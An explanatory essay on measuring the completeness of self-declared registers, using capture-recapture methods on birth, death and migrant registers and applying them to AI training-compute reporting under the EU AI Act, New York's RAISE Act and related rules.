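# How Completely Registration and Self-Declaration Capture Hidden and Foreign Actors

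## What completeness means and how it is measured

A registration window is a fixed period in which people, firms or states that are required to declare themselves can do so without penalty, or with a reduced one. Governments have opened such windows for migrants without papers, owners of newly restricted firearms and taxpayers with undisclosed accounts abroad. Arms-control treaties give new members a deadline for declaring their nuclear material or chemical weapons. Some AI laws now similarly require developers to report training runs (the computations that produce an AI model's parameters from data) above a set size. All of these schemes rely on self-declaration, which is information that an actor gives about itself, whether voluntarily or because the law requires it.

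The resulting register lists only those who came forward. Its completeness is the share of those who should be on it who are on it. A government that receives 40,000 applications may have reached 95% of those eligible, or 40%, and it cannot tell which from the applications alone. It also needs to know how many should be registered, which is hard to establish because the total includes hidden actors, people or organisations under the duty whom the authority does not know of before they declare. The total often includes cross-border actors too, whose person, assets or equipment lie partly or wholly outside the authority's territory. A hidden actor may be based inside that territory, and a large foreign company can be well known to the authority but still hard to compel.

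Statisticians have long faced this problem with births and deaths, many of which go unregistered even though nearly every country requires registration. Under the strict United Nations definition, which the World Bank's *Goal 17* reproduces, civil registration is complete when every birth, death or similar event in the population within a given period has a record. The standards used in practice are looser. The development goal's target is to register 100% of births but only 80% of deaths. Moriyama, in *Measurement of Birth and Death Registration Completeness*, cites a UN criterion of 90% or more, and adds that some countries rated "complete" may not meet it, since there is no simple test to validate the rating.

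### Correct entries and missing ones

A declaration can be correct but incomplete. For example, a company might declare three compute clusters (sets of AI chips connected so they can work on one training run) and give the right number of chips for each, but omit a fourth cluster. If it instead lists all four but understates the number of chips in one, the list of clusters is complete but one entry is incorrect.

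Nuclear inspectors distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, which is much harder to check. An inspector checking correctness starts from an entry, with an address to visit and a figure to compare, while one checking completeness has to consider every place where something undeclared could be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, separating the task of verifying that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules from that of verifying that no undeclared uses exist. It divides the second task into accounting for the use of known data centres and establishing that there are no hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips. A register of clusters could therefore be complete while a register of training runs was not, if an owner had run an unreported job on a machine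 the authority already had on file.

### By number and by size

Suppose 100 firms must register their AI chips. Ninety firms with 1,000 chips each register, and ten firms with 9,000 chips each do not. The register is then 90% complete by number of firms but 50% complete by number of chips, because it covers 90,000 of the 180,000 chips. The first measure suits a ministry that wants to write to every chip owner, and the second suits one that wants to know where the computing power is.

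A register can also be much more complete by size than by number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A register listing only those five companies would be 71% complete by size but close to empty by number. Individual sites vary in size almost as much. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest by power of the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI lists, makes up 1% of the entries but about 8% of the power capacity.

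The right measure of completeness depends on the register's purpose. High completeness weighted by size is reassuring when only the very largest actors can cause the harm in question, even if many small ones are missing, but it is nearly useless when one small actor can cause the harm, as one gun owner can.

A completeness figure also depends on the population chosen, so anyone who quotes one has to state what it is a share of. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of about 500 machines from public sources. The list is an outside survey rather than an official register, but its completeness can be assessed in the same way. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, yet they found a matching machine for about half of the 25 largest training runs on record.

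Measured completeness can also depend on when the count is made. Moriyama notes that in some countries late birth registrations jump when parents discover that a child needs proof of age to enrol in school. A birth register that looked incomplete in the year of the births may look much more complete six years later, even if officials run it the same way.

### Three ways to estimate what is missing

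The most direct check is to take an independent list, compiled for another purpose, and look up each name in the register. Moriyama describes how officials match infant death records to birth records. A baby with a death certificate must have been born, so a missing birth record is a proven gap. Baptism, hospital and school lists can be used the same way. For bank accounts or compute clusters, the natural equivalent is third-party reporting, where someone else, such as a bank, a cloud company or a chip seller, provides information on an actor. This method yields names, so the authority can write to the people it has missed.

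Its weakness is that the other list also has gaps, which may be the same ones. The longer technical paper behind Moriyama's article, also called *Measurement of Birth and Death Registration Completeness*, reports that early checks used newspaper birth notices, school censuses and baptismal records. Many of these checks overestimated completeness because the lists were incomplete or not independent of registration. Parents who put a birth notice in the newspaper, for example, are probably also more likely to register the birth. In a later test, the postal service delivered a postage-free card to every known household asking about births and deaths in the past twelve months, which extended the check beyond families already in such records.

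A residual estimates what a register misses by subtracting what is registered from a total taken from another source. Any error in that total carries over into the estimate. For deaths, *Estimating the completeness of death registration* explains that the total can come from the Global Burden of Disease Study's or the UN population division's estimates for each country. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the computing capacity of the data centres on its list with the capacity implied by chip sales, and estimates that the list covered 46% of the world total as of 3 December 2026. The 90% confidence interval runs from 30% to 79%, so the list could be missing anywhere from 21% to 70% of the world's capacity.

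A residual also doesn't identify the missing owners, but breaking it down can show something about them. Pilz and colleagues did this for their list. They had found 20–37% of all Nvidia H100 chips, under 4% of the TPU chips that Google makes for itself, and about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China. By company, coverage ranged from 43% for Meta to zero for Apple. The gaps reflect the owners' habits and motives. Companies may keep quiet to leave rivals guessing, or publicise only their largest machines. Chinese owners may want to avoid the attention of American regulators, which would give them a reason to stay off every list, official or not.

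When nobody knows the total, two overlapping lists can stand in for it. Call the true number of actors N. The register holds n1 of them, an independent survey finds n2, and m appear on both. Suppose the survey is equally likely to find a registered actor and an unregistered one. Then the survey's finds are a fair sample with respect to registration, and the share of them on the register should equal the share of all actors on the register:

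m / n2 = n1 / N

Rearranging gives the estimate of the total:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Biologists used this arithmetic to count wild animals by catching, marking, releasing and recapturing them. In *On A Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, Chandrasekar and Deming (1949) applied it to vital registration by comparing registration records with a household survey and sorting the events by whether the two sources agreed. They tried the method on data from India. American officials used it to estimate how many people the 1950 census had missed, according to *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023).

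Now suppose a register lists 40 compute clusters, an independent survey finds 30, and 24 are on both.

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Not on the register | 6 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 30 | unknown | N |

The formula gives N = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two lists contain 46 clusters (24 + 16 + 6), so an estimated four are on neither, and the register is 40/50, or 80%, complete. A quicker way to get the same figure is to take the share of the survey's clusters that were on the register, 24 out of 30. The estimate therefore depends on whether those 30 clusters are typical of all clusters.

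Real applications work in much the same way with larger numbers. In *Completeness and reliability of mortality data in Viet Nam*, one set of death registers in two provinces recorded 1,335 deaths, a second set recorded 1,231, and 1,099 deaths appeared in both. The estimated total was 1,495, which makes the first set 89.3% complete. With more than a thousand matches, the margin of error was under two percentage points. With 24 matches it is far wider, with a standard error of about three on the 50 clusters, not counting any doubt about the method itself.

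### Why the estimate is usually too favourable

The formula needs accurate matching. *No one data source captures all* matched maternal deaths in Indonesia on the woman's name, her husband's name, her address and the date of death. Moriyama warns that stricter rules for a match produce fewer matches. A missed match makes a register look less complete than it is. If the analyst in the cluster example misses two matches because the owner registered the clusters under a subsidiary's name, m falls to 22, the estimated total rises to about 55 and completeness drops to 73%.

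The two lists also have to cover the same territory. In a New Delhi study that Moriyama cites, many pregnant women left the area to give birth at their mothers' homes, so their babies belonged in another district's register. The same problem arises constantly with cross-border actors. If a survey counts every cluster that a country's firms own, but the register covers only clusters inside the country, some of the clusters that seem to be missing from the register will be abroad, where it doesn't apply.

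Errors of matching and territory can be fixed with enough work, but dependence between the lists is a worse problem. Suppose that 14 clusters, rather than four, have escaped both lists. The true total is then 60 and the register is 67% complete, but the analyst would still see 40, 30 and 24, and would still calculate a total of 50. As *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* points out, independence cannot be verified from the data with two lists, which is why the design of the lists matters so much.

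Nobody has to conspire for this to happen. It is enough that some actors are easier to find than others, a point that *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) takes from earlier work on capture and recapture. Imagine that half of the 60 clusters belong to prominent firms and half to discreet ones:

| Owners | Clusters | On the register | In the survey | On both | On neither |
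|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent firms | 30 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Discreet firms | 30 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 14 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 14 |

Within each group the lists are independent, and the formula gives the right answer: 30 × 21 / 21 = 30 for the prominent firms and 10 × 9 / 3 = 30 for the discreet ones. When the groups are pooled, it gives only 50. An analyst who knew which firms were discreet could estimate each group separately and recover the ten firms missing from the pooled estimate. But analysts rarely know which group a hidden actor belongs to, and lists can remain dependent even within groups.

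*On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that studies of public health and population commonly find dependence in this direction, which leads them to underestimate the total. The opposite also occurs. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) mentions HIV and drug use as fields where people on one list are less likely to be on the other. A survey team that skipped sites it already knew from the register would create the same effect. In the cluster example, correcting for this opposite dependence could at most reduce the estimate of four unseen clusters to zero, which would make the register 87% complete, but the data put no upper limit on how many clusters avoid both lists.

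Moriyama thinks the assumption of independence poses no problem unless the survey itself prompts people to register, and he advises keeping the purpose of the study from the interviewers. That may be reasonable for births, which most parents have little cause to hide. It is much less reasonable for owners who stay off a register on purpose, since they will also avoid press releases and anything else a survey team might work from. Even a very large overlap between two sources is weak evidence that few cases are missing from both. *Estimating completeness of national and subnational death reporting in Brazil* linked two national death registers for 2016 and found 94% of reported deaths on both, 2% only on one and 4% only on the other. On those shares the formula implies that fewer than one death in a thousand escaped both registers, but that figure would be the same if there were a group of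 deaths that neither register ever reached.

Better survey design can make the lists somewhat less dependent on each other. A survey of clusters that starts from company announcements will mostly find companies that announce their clusters. Epoch AI also checks satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, which a data centre usually needs whether or not its owner wants publicity. Some dependence remains, because large sites are easier to see from above and probably more likely to be on a register. Epoch AI expects that it has missed many sites under 100 megawatts.

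A third list lets the analyst estimate how far the lists in each pair depend on each other. Two lists yield three counts (on both, only on the first, only on the second), and the basic model uses all three to estimate the total and each list's rate of capture. Three lists yield seven counts, enough to estimate the dependence as well. The analyst must still assume something about the actors who are on none of the three lists. Without a third list, the cluster example is best read as showing that the register is probably at most 80% complete.

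### Four views of the missing

Supporters of legalisation programmes for migrants argue that a register is worth having even when some people stay off it, because the authority can protect and deal with everyone who is on it. Sceptics, who often cite firearms, reply that mainly law-abiding people register, while the people the register was meant for do not. Others conclude from the history of offshore bank accounts that completeness depends on the odds of discovery, and that people come forward once banks or foreign governments start to report on them. The prevailing view in nuclear and chemical arms control is that no declaration deserves trust until inspectors have checked it and looked for omissions.

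## What large training runs must declare under current rules

Which of these views fits AI depends partly on what developers must declare, and current rules require less than one might expect. Most of the rules identify developers by how much computation they used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Legal duties begin at 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in New York and California.

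### How to count training compute

One way to estimate the total starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data or for each other. The other way starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

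Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the small pieces of text or other data it learns from. For each token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5×10^13). The model formula gives

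6 × 4×10^11 × 1.5×10^13 = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

Now suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an Nvidia H100), and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they do 16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4×10^18 FLOP per second. Dividing 3.6×10^25 by that speed gives 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days. This run is well above the European threshold but only about a third of the American one, which the same chips would take about six months to reach.

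A developer can check the two formulas against each other, but an outsider usually can't. Someone who knows the size of a cluster and how long it was busy still has to guess the utilisation, and near a threshold that guess can determine whether the run appears to cross it. If 100,000 of these chips work on one model for 32 days, the total is 1.1×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 9.7×10^25 at 35%.

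The model formula should count only the parameters a model uses for any one token, which in many recent models is only part of the total. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 400 billion of them at a time would need the same 3.6×10^25 FLOP as the model above. The formula fits reinforcement learning less well. There, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, so the chips spend much of their time producing attempts, and counting chips and hours is safer.

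The European Commission accepts either method. In its guidelines of July 2025, it asks for an estimate that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. New York's definition of a frontier model contains no formula. The National Law Review, a legal news site, advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions and why they think the law does or does not cover them. Developers therefore judge for themselves whether they are covered before they file anything, and one that concludes it is below the threshold will normally send nothing.

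### The American reports of 2023 to 2025

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or intending to develop very powerful general models. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, their protection against theft and intrusion, who held the trained parameters, and the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

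The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large compute cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The interim threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections, or about 100,000 of the chips in the example. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

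The two duties let the department compare cluster owners' reports with developers' reports. If an owner reported 100,000 chips and no developer reported a large run on them, an official could ask what the chips were being used for. This comparison could miss a run on the 16,000-chip cluster, which is far below the cluster threshold but could still produce a model above 10^26 FLOP in six months. Only the developer's own report would have revealed that run.

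The order set no penalty itself but relied on the Defense Production Act, under which anyone who wilfully withholds required information can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and having developers include runs planned for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

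### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower and applies it to each model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider may also argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission then decides.

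The total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning before release and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the example model, that threshold would be 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk without a notice from its provider, if it learns of the model some other way. It can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can ask providers for information. The European list can therefore include developers who never came forward, but only if the Commission hears of them.

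Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders need this list to check whether it omits any known large models, but the Act sets no date for the first edition.

Even an accurate list would have lawful gaps until 2 August 2027, because models already on the market when the duties began on 2 August 2025 have until then to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

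### New York's registration window

The registration window now open is in New York, under the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026 and that large developers have 52 days to register, until the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

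Unlike taking an amnesty, registering in December does not mean admitting to an earlier offence, because no one has to register before the Act takes effect. Fear of self-incrimination may keep people away from other disclosure windows, but it should matter little here.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations count, a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing part of the training in whole numbers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so three stages of 4×10^25 operations on the same model would together exceed the threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is classed as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues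 above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Only large frontier developers have to register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law that creates the duty, lists what they must file:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its owners, down to a 5% stake for a private company (including those who held such a stake in the past five years) and down to 50% for a listed one;
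- three contacts, the first of whom answers questions from the authorities.

This list doesn't mention models, chips or training runs, so a company that has trained one frontier model would file the same kind of statement as a company that has trained ten. Each would have to renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported information changes. Starting another large run doesn't change that information, so it would not require a new filing. DIGIT, the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that runs the register, can demand more, because the section lets it prescribe the contents of the form and, as Mondaq notes, the Act also lets it write rules for additional reporting.

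Developers must also disclose some information about the models themselves. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of establishing, or having enough information to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that developers must warn the police or a similar authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send DIGIT a quarterly summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. According to the National Law Review, the department's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends.

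Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies a gap in these arrangements. The state has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to test AI systems, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, and the RAISE Act leaves unreleased models out of its reach. The criticism is fair as it applies to the public and the centre. DIGIT will be slightly better informed because of the confidential quarterly summaries of risks, but these need not include how many models a company has trained or how much computation each one took.

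DIGIT must publish the names of developers that file, but the section requiring this does not take effect until 1 January. Reporters covering the portal's opening have named developers expected on the list but have not confirmed that any are on it. The Paypers, a payments trade publication, names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, although the Act itself names no companies.

### Whom the revenue test leaves out

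The RAISE Act also covers frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less, although some press reports imply otherwise. These developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but they don't have to register, so DIGIT might first hear of one when the developer publishes a report or has an accident.

An earlier version of the Act would have treated some of them as large developers. According to Mondaq, it defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models, regardless of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change to a revenue test as narrowing the group that has the additional duties.

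A laboratory might raise $3 billion from investors, spend $400 million on training two models above the threshold and earn $50 million from customers. It would have been a large developer under the earlier test but isn't under the final one, because investment doesn't count as revenue. If its revenue passed $500 million during 2027, it wouldn't become a large developer, and so wouldn't have to register, until January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a big company can qualify even if its own revenue is low, because the revenues of affiliates count.

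The cost of training suggests that few developers fall into this gap, though the number is hard to estimate. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours on the kind of chip in the example at 40% utilisation, which costs about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can spend that much on one model, but a well-funded start-up can, and more companies will be able to as computation gets cheaper.

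The gap therefore probably matters less for the number of developers missing from the register than for the register's purpose. Every developer in the gap has, by definition, trained or started training a model above the threshold that the state chose as its measure of danger. A company's revenue indicates something about its ability to pay for lawyers and safety staff, but very little about what its model can do.

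The Act also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium, and accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic research on AI. Government bodies seem to fall outside it too, since its definition of a person covers companies, individuals and other nongovernmental organisations. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, though the developer can be headquartered elsewhere.

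### What happens to a developer that stays away

A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without filing faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a full year), after notice and a hearing, plus whatever it owes towards the office's costs. The same daily rate applies to a company that fails to correct false information.

The Attorney General can seek much larger fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, if a developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes certain false statements, doesn't report an incident, or violates its own safety framework. Failing to register might count as failing to submit a required document, and under the Act, the daily penalty is added to any others. But the National Law Review treats the two penalties as distinct provisions, and The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined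 to say how the state would act against companies that don't register.

The Act's wording has two further weaknesses. The larger fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that conceals an incident would break the law without risking a fine under that provision. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act doesn't define that term. It presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a company could contest a penalty on the grounds that the term is undefined.

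None of this matters until the state knows that the company exists and meets both tests. The section on registration has no procedure for finding developers that don't register. The state doesn't need one for a company such as OpenAI, but for a less prominent developer, an official would have to establish the revenue of a company that may be private and the amount of computation used to train a model that it may never have released.

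Tips from insiders could help. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that the Attorney General's office has publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. Members of the public can also report incidents to DIGIT. DIGIT's funding may also help a little, because large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares. Each missing company probably raises the bill for the others, which gives them a reason to point it out.

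The state is still hiring staff to follow up such leads. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026. The Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, a week after the portal opened, and was still recruiting for it. State AI laws also face political opposition. Spangler notes that a presidential order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge those that conflict with the administration's policy.

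StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the act that would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, require independent audits and possibly limit the computing resources that companies use. Regulators would find that limit very hard to apply without some record of what each company is running, which the current register doesn't provide.

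### Other states, China and the G7

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but California gives them 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation. The state does not require developers to register, so it has no list of them to check for completeness. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, but with independent compliance audits. An auditor might find an undisclosed training run in a company's records, but only if the company already accepts that the law applies to it.

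China's filing system, by contrast, is mainly meant to control what AI services tell the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider of a generative AI service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The duty has no compute threshold, so the provider of a small chatbot may have to file, while a company that trains a far larger model but never offers it to the Chinese public does not. The authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Suspension is a serious threat to a company that wants customers in China, but not to a developer that offers no public service there.

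The G7's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process is voluntary. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The framework has no compute threshold and imposes no fines. The first reports, in April 2025, came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Completeness is hard to define here because no company is required to take part, and a company's absence doesn't show that it has anything to hide.

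### Developers, models and runs

These schemes record different things. New York registers developers, and the G7 framework collects reports by organisation. The EU registers models, and China's filings cover services and their algorithms. Only the revoked American order required companies to report training itself, including planned training.

To see the difference, suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue, active in both New York and the EU, carries out the four training runs below in one year. Its entry in New York's register would be the same whichever of them it did, as long as at least one made it a frontier developer.

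| Training | US order, if still in force | EU AI Act | New York, beyond the company's registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10^26 FLOP, model released in both places | Reported | Notified | Public transparency report |
| 4×10^25 FLOP, model released in both places | Not reported | Notified | Nothing |
| 1.5×10^26 FLOP, model for staff in the United States only | Reported | Probably not notified | Risks may appear in a confidential quarterly summary |
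| 1.5×10^26 FLOP planned for a public release, then abandoned halfway | Reported | Notified, if the company followed the two-week rule | Nothing |

The European entry for the staff-only model is uncertain because the duty falls on providers, who place models on the EU market, and this company never meant to do so. The abandoned run had used 7.5×10^25 FLOP, and anyone who kept the files might still find its results useful. New York would learn of the run only if the company chose to disclose it.

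None of these omissions would be illegal. They would be in addition to any undeclared runs, which are runs above the threshold that a developer has not reported. An official who found a large unexplained job on a cluster would therefore first have to work out whether anyone had a duty to declare it. Once DIGIT publishes its list, anyone can compare it with the developers of the largest known models. A developer missing from the list might be exempt, below the revenue line, outside New York or in breach, and the state could write to ask which applies. If a run never led to a public model, there is no developer name to look up.

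## The case that a register helps even when some stay off it

A register meant to find every large training run has a serious gap if it misses an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has heard of. That gap matters less to people who want a register mainly for the names it does contain. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued for such a register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

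Officials could learn about a large model only what its developer chose to disclose, and developers could only guess at what their rivals had. The proposed remedy was a simple confidential filing. Developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developers would keep the model and the data, and registering would bring no other obligations for the time being. The filing would still require more than New York's current registration form, which covers the company and not its models.

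With a register, the government would know who was responsible for each registered model, which would help it enforce existing laws, such as export controls and the ban on developing biological weapons. It would also build up a staff who understood the technology. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer design for the same idea that Hadfield co-wrote, adds a legal benefit. A company that registers has to name someone who can accept court papers, so anyone with a claim against it knows where to send them. None of this requires a complete list. An official who needs to warn developers about a newly discovered danger could reach most of them through a register that is 80% complete, but without one might reach only the few companies the ministry already has contact details for.

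Hadfield and colleagues also think the gaps in a register are useful. They expect most, if not all, of those who comply to be people who "mean no harm to society". They count this as a benefit, though a sceptic would call it the scheme's main defect. Their reason is that a developer that avoids such a light duty gives the police a reason to look at it more closely.

This argument gets stronger as registration gets easier. If filing took a year and exposed trade secrets, many honest developers would stay off the register, so a developer's absence would mean little. If filing takes an afternoon and the answers stay confidential, an honest developer has little reason not to register, and absence becomes more suspicious. Registering is still not strong evidence of honesty, because a dishonest developer can also file in an afternoon.

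### Registering to gain something

People also come forward when the register gives them something they want. The largest recent example is the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens living in the United Kingdom, and their families, keep the right to live there after Brexit. The country has no population register, so the government did not know which residents were EU citizens (Sumption 2020, *Not Settled Yet?*). Most of them were therefore hidden actors, even though they were living in the country lawfully and had no reason to conceal it.

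The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, estimated beforehand that 3.5 million to 4.1 million people would be eligible by the end of 2020. People had 27 months to apply, from the scheme's full opening on 30 March 2019 to the deadline of 30 June 2021. Applying was free and, in early tests, took most people less than half an hour. Anyone with five years' residence could get permanent "settled" status, and more recent arrivals could get a temporary version and apply again later. Those who didn't apply stood to lose their legal right to live in the country.

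The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme quarterly statistics, June 2021* (2021) reports that the scheme had received 6,050,860 applications from an estimated 5,548,440 people by the deadline. About 4.9 million of them already had their new status. The number of people who applied was 35% above the top of the earlier range.

People who missed the EU Settlement Scheme's deadline could still apply if they had reasonable grounds for the delay, such as serious illness or an abusive relationship. The Home Office's *EU Settlement Scheme quarterly statistics, September 2023* (2023) reports 560,570 late applications in the 27 months after the deadline. Officials had granted status in 39% of the late cases they had decided. The Home Office tightened its rules on valid applications in August 2023, but *EU citizens living in the UK* (2025), a briefing from the Migration Observatory at Oxford University,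 reports about 97,000 more late applications during 2024.

The United States had run a faster exercise eighty years earlier. On 28 June 1940, with war under way in Europe, Congress passed the Alien Registration Act, which required nearly all non-citizens aged 14 or over to register at a post office, answer 15 questions and give their fingerprints. According to *The A-Files* (Burnes and Louie, 2013), officials expected around 3.6 million people. Registration ran for about four months, from late August to 26 December.

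Sources differ on the final count. Digital History's *The Alien Registration Act or Smith Act of 1940* gives 4,741,971 registrations within four months, while Burnes and Louie, archivists at the US National Archives, report more than five million forms. Both figures are at least 30% above the estimate.

How officials treated people who came forward late is less clear than in the British case. The register stayed open, and the National Archives puts the total at over 5.6 million by March 1944, but that includes people who had arrived in the country since 1940, so it doesn't show how many people registered late.

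The 1940 register offered less than the British one, though it did offer something. Each person who registered received a card as proof. The U.S. Committee for Refugees and Immigrants, a charity, writes that the Act also held out a suspension of deportation to some who registered, if they could show good character and if deporting them would cause serious economic harm to a family member with the right to live there. The government worked hard to calm fears as well. Officials of German, Italian and Polish descent spoke on the radio in their own languages, and newspapers printed photographs of foreign actors and musicians filling in the form. (When the government revived alien registration in 2025, it offered those who registered no such protection.)

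Neither case shows how much the benefit alone mattered, because both schemes were compulsory. The timing of the British applications suggests that the fear of losing a status mattered as much as the wish to gain one. Applications peaked in October 2019, when Britain seemed about to leave the EU without an agreement, and the third-busiest month was June 2021, when the deadline fell. Both cases do show that millions of people whom the authorities couldn't have listed by name will come forward within months if the process is easy and they have little to fear from it.

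### What a count above the estimate proves

Both registers ended up well above the official estimate, and it is tempting to conclude that nearly everyone came forward. To see why that doesn't follow, let R be the number of people on the register, F the number of those who shouldn't be on it, and M the number who should be on it but are missing. The number who should be on it, N, is then

N = R − F + M

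and the register's completeness is (R − F) / N.

If an official finds that R is larger than the estimate of N, then the estimate was too low, F is large, or both. The official can't infer anything about M from this comparison.

In the British case, officials had checked and accepted about 4.9 million people by the deadline, so R − F was at least that large. N must have been at least 0.8 million above the top of the ministry's range, so the estimate was clearly too low. The ministry would have seen the same applications whether the register of accepted people was 100% complete, with nobody missing, or 80% complete, with 1.2 million missing.

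The late applications at least set an upper limit on how complete the register was. Of the 507,270 decided by September 2023, 39%, or about 198,000, came from people who had qualified all along but missed the deadline. Even if all 5.55 million people who applied in time were eligible, the register can't have been more than about 97% complete on the day the window closed. We can't set a lower limit because nobody has counted the people who still haven't applied. Sumption concluded in 2020 that the government would have to measure them directly, through surveys or administrative records, and that better population estimates alone wouldn't solve the problem.

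The estimate was too low partly because the ministry based it on a survey of EU citizens living in the country at one time. Anyone who had lived there before 2021, however briefly, could potentially apply, so applications accumulated over the years and included people who had since left. The BBC's *Brexit* reported more than 760,000 approved applications from Romanians, against an estimate of about 400,000 Romanian residents.

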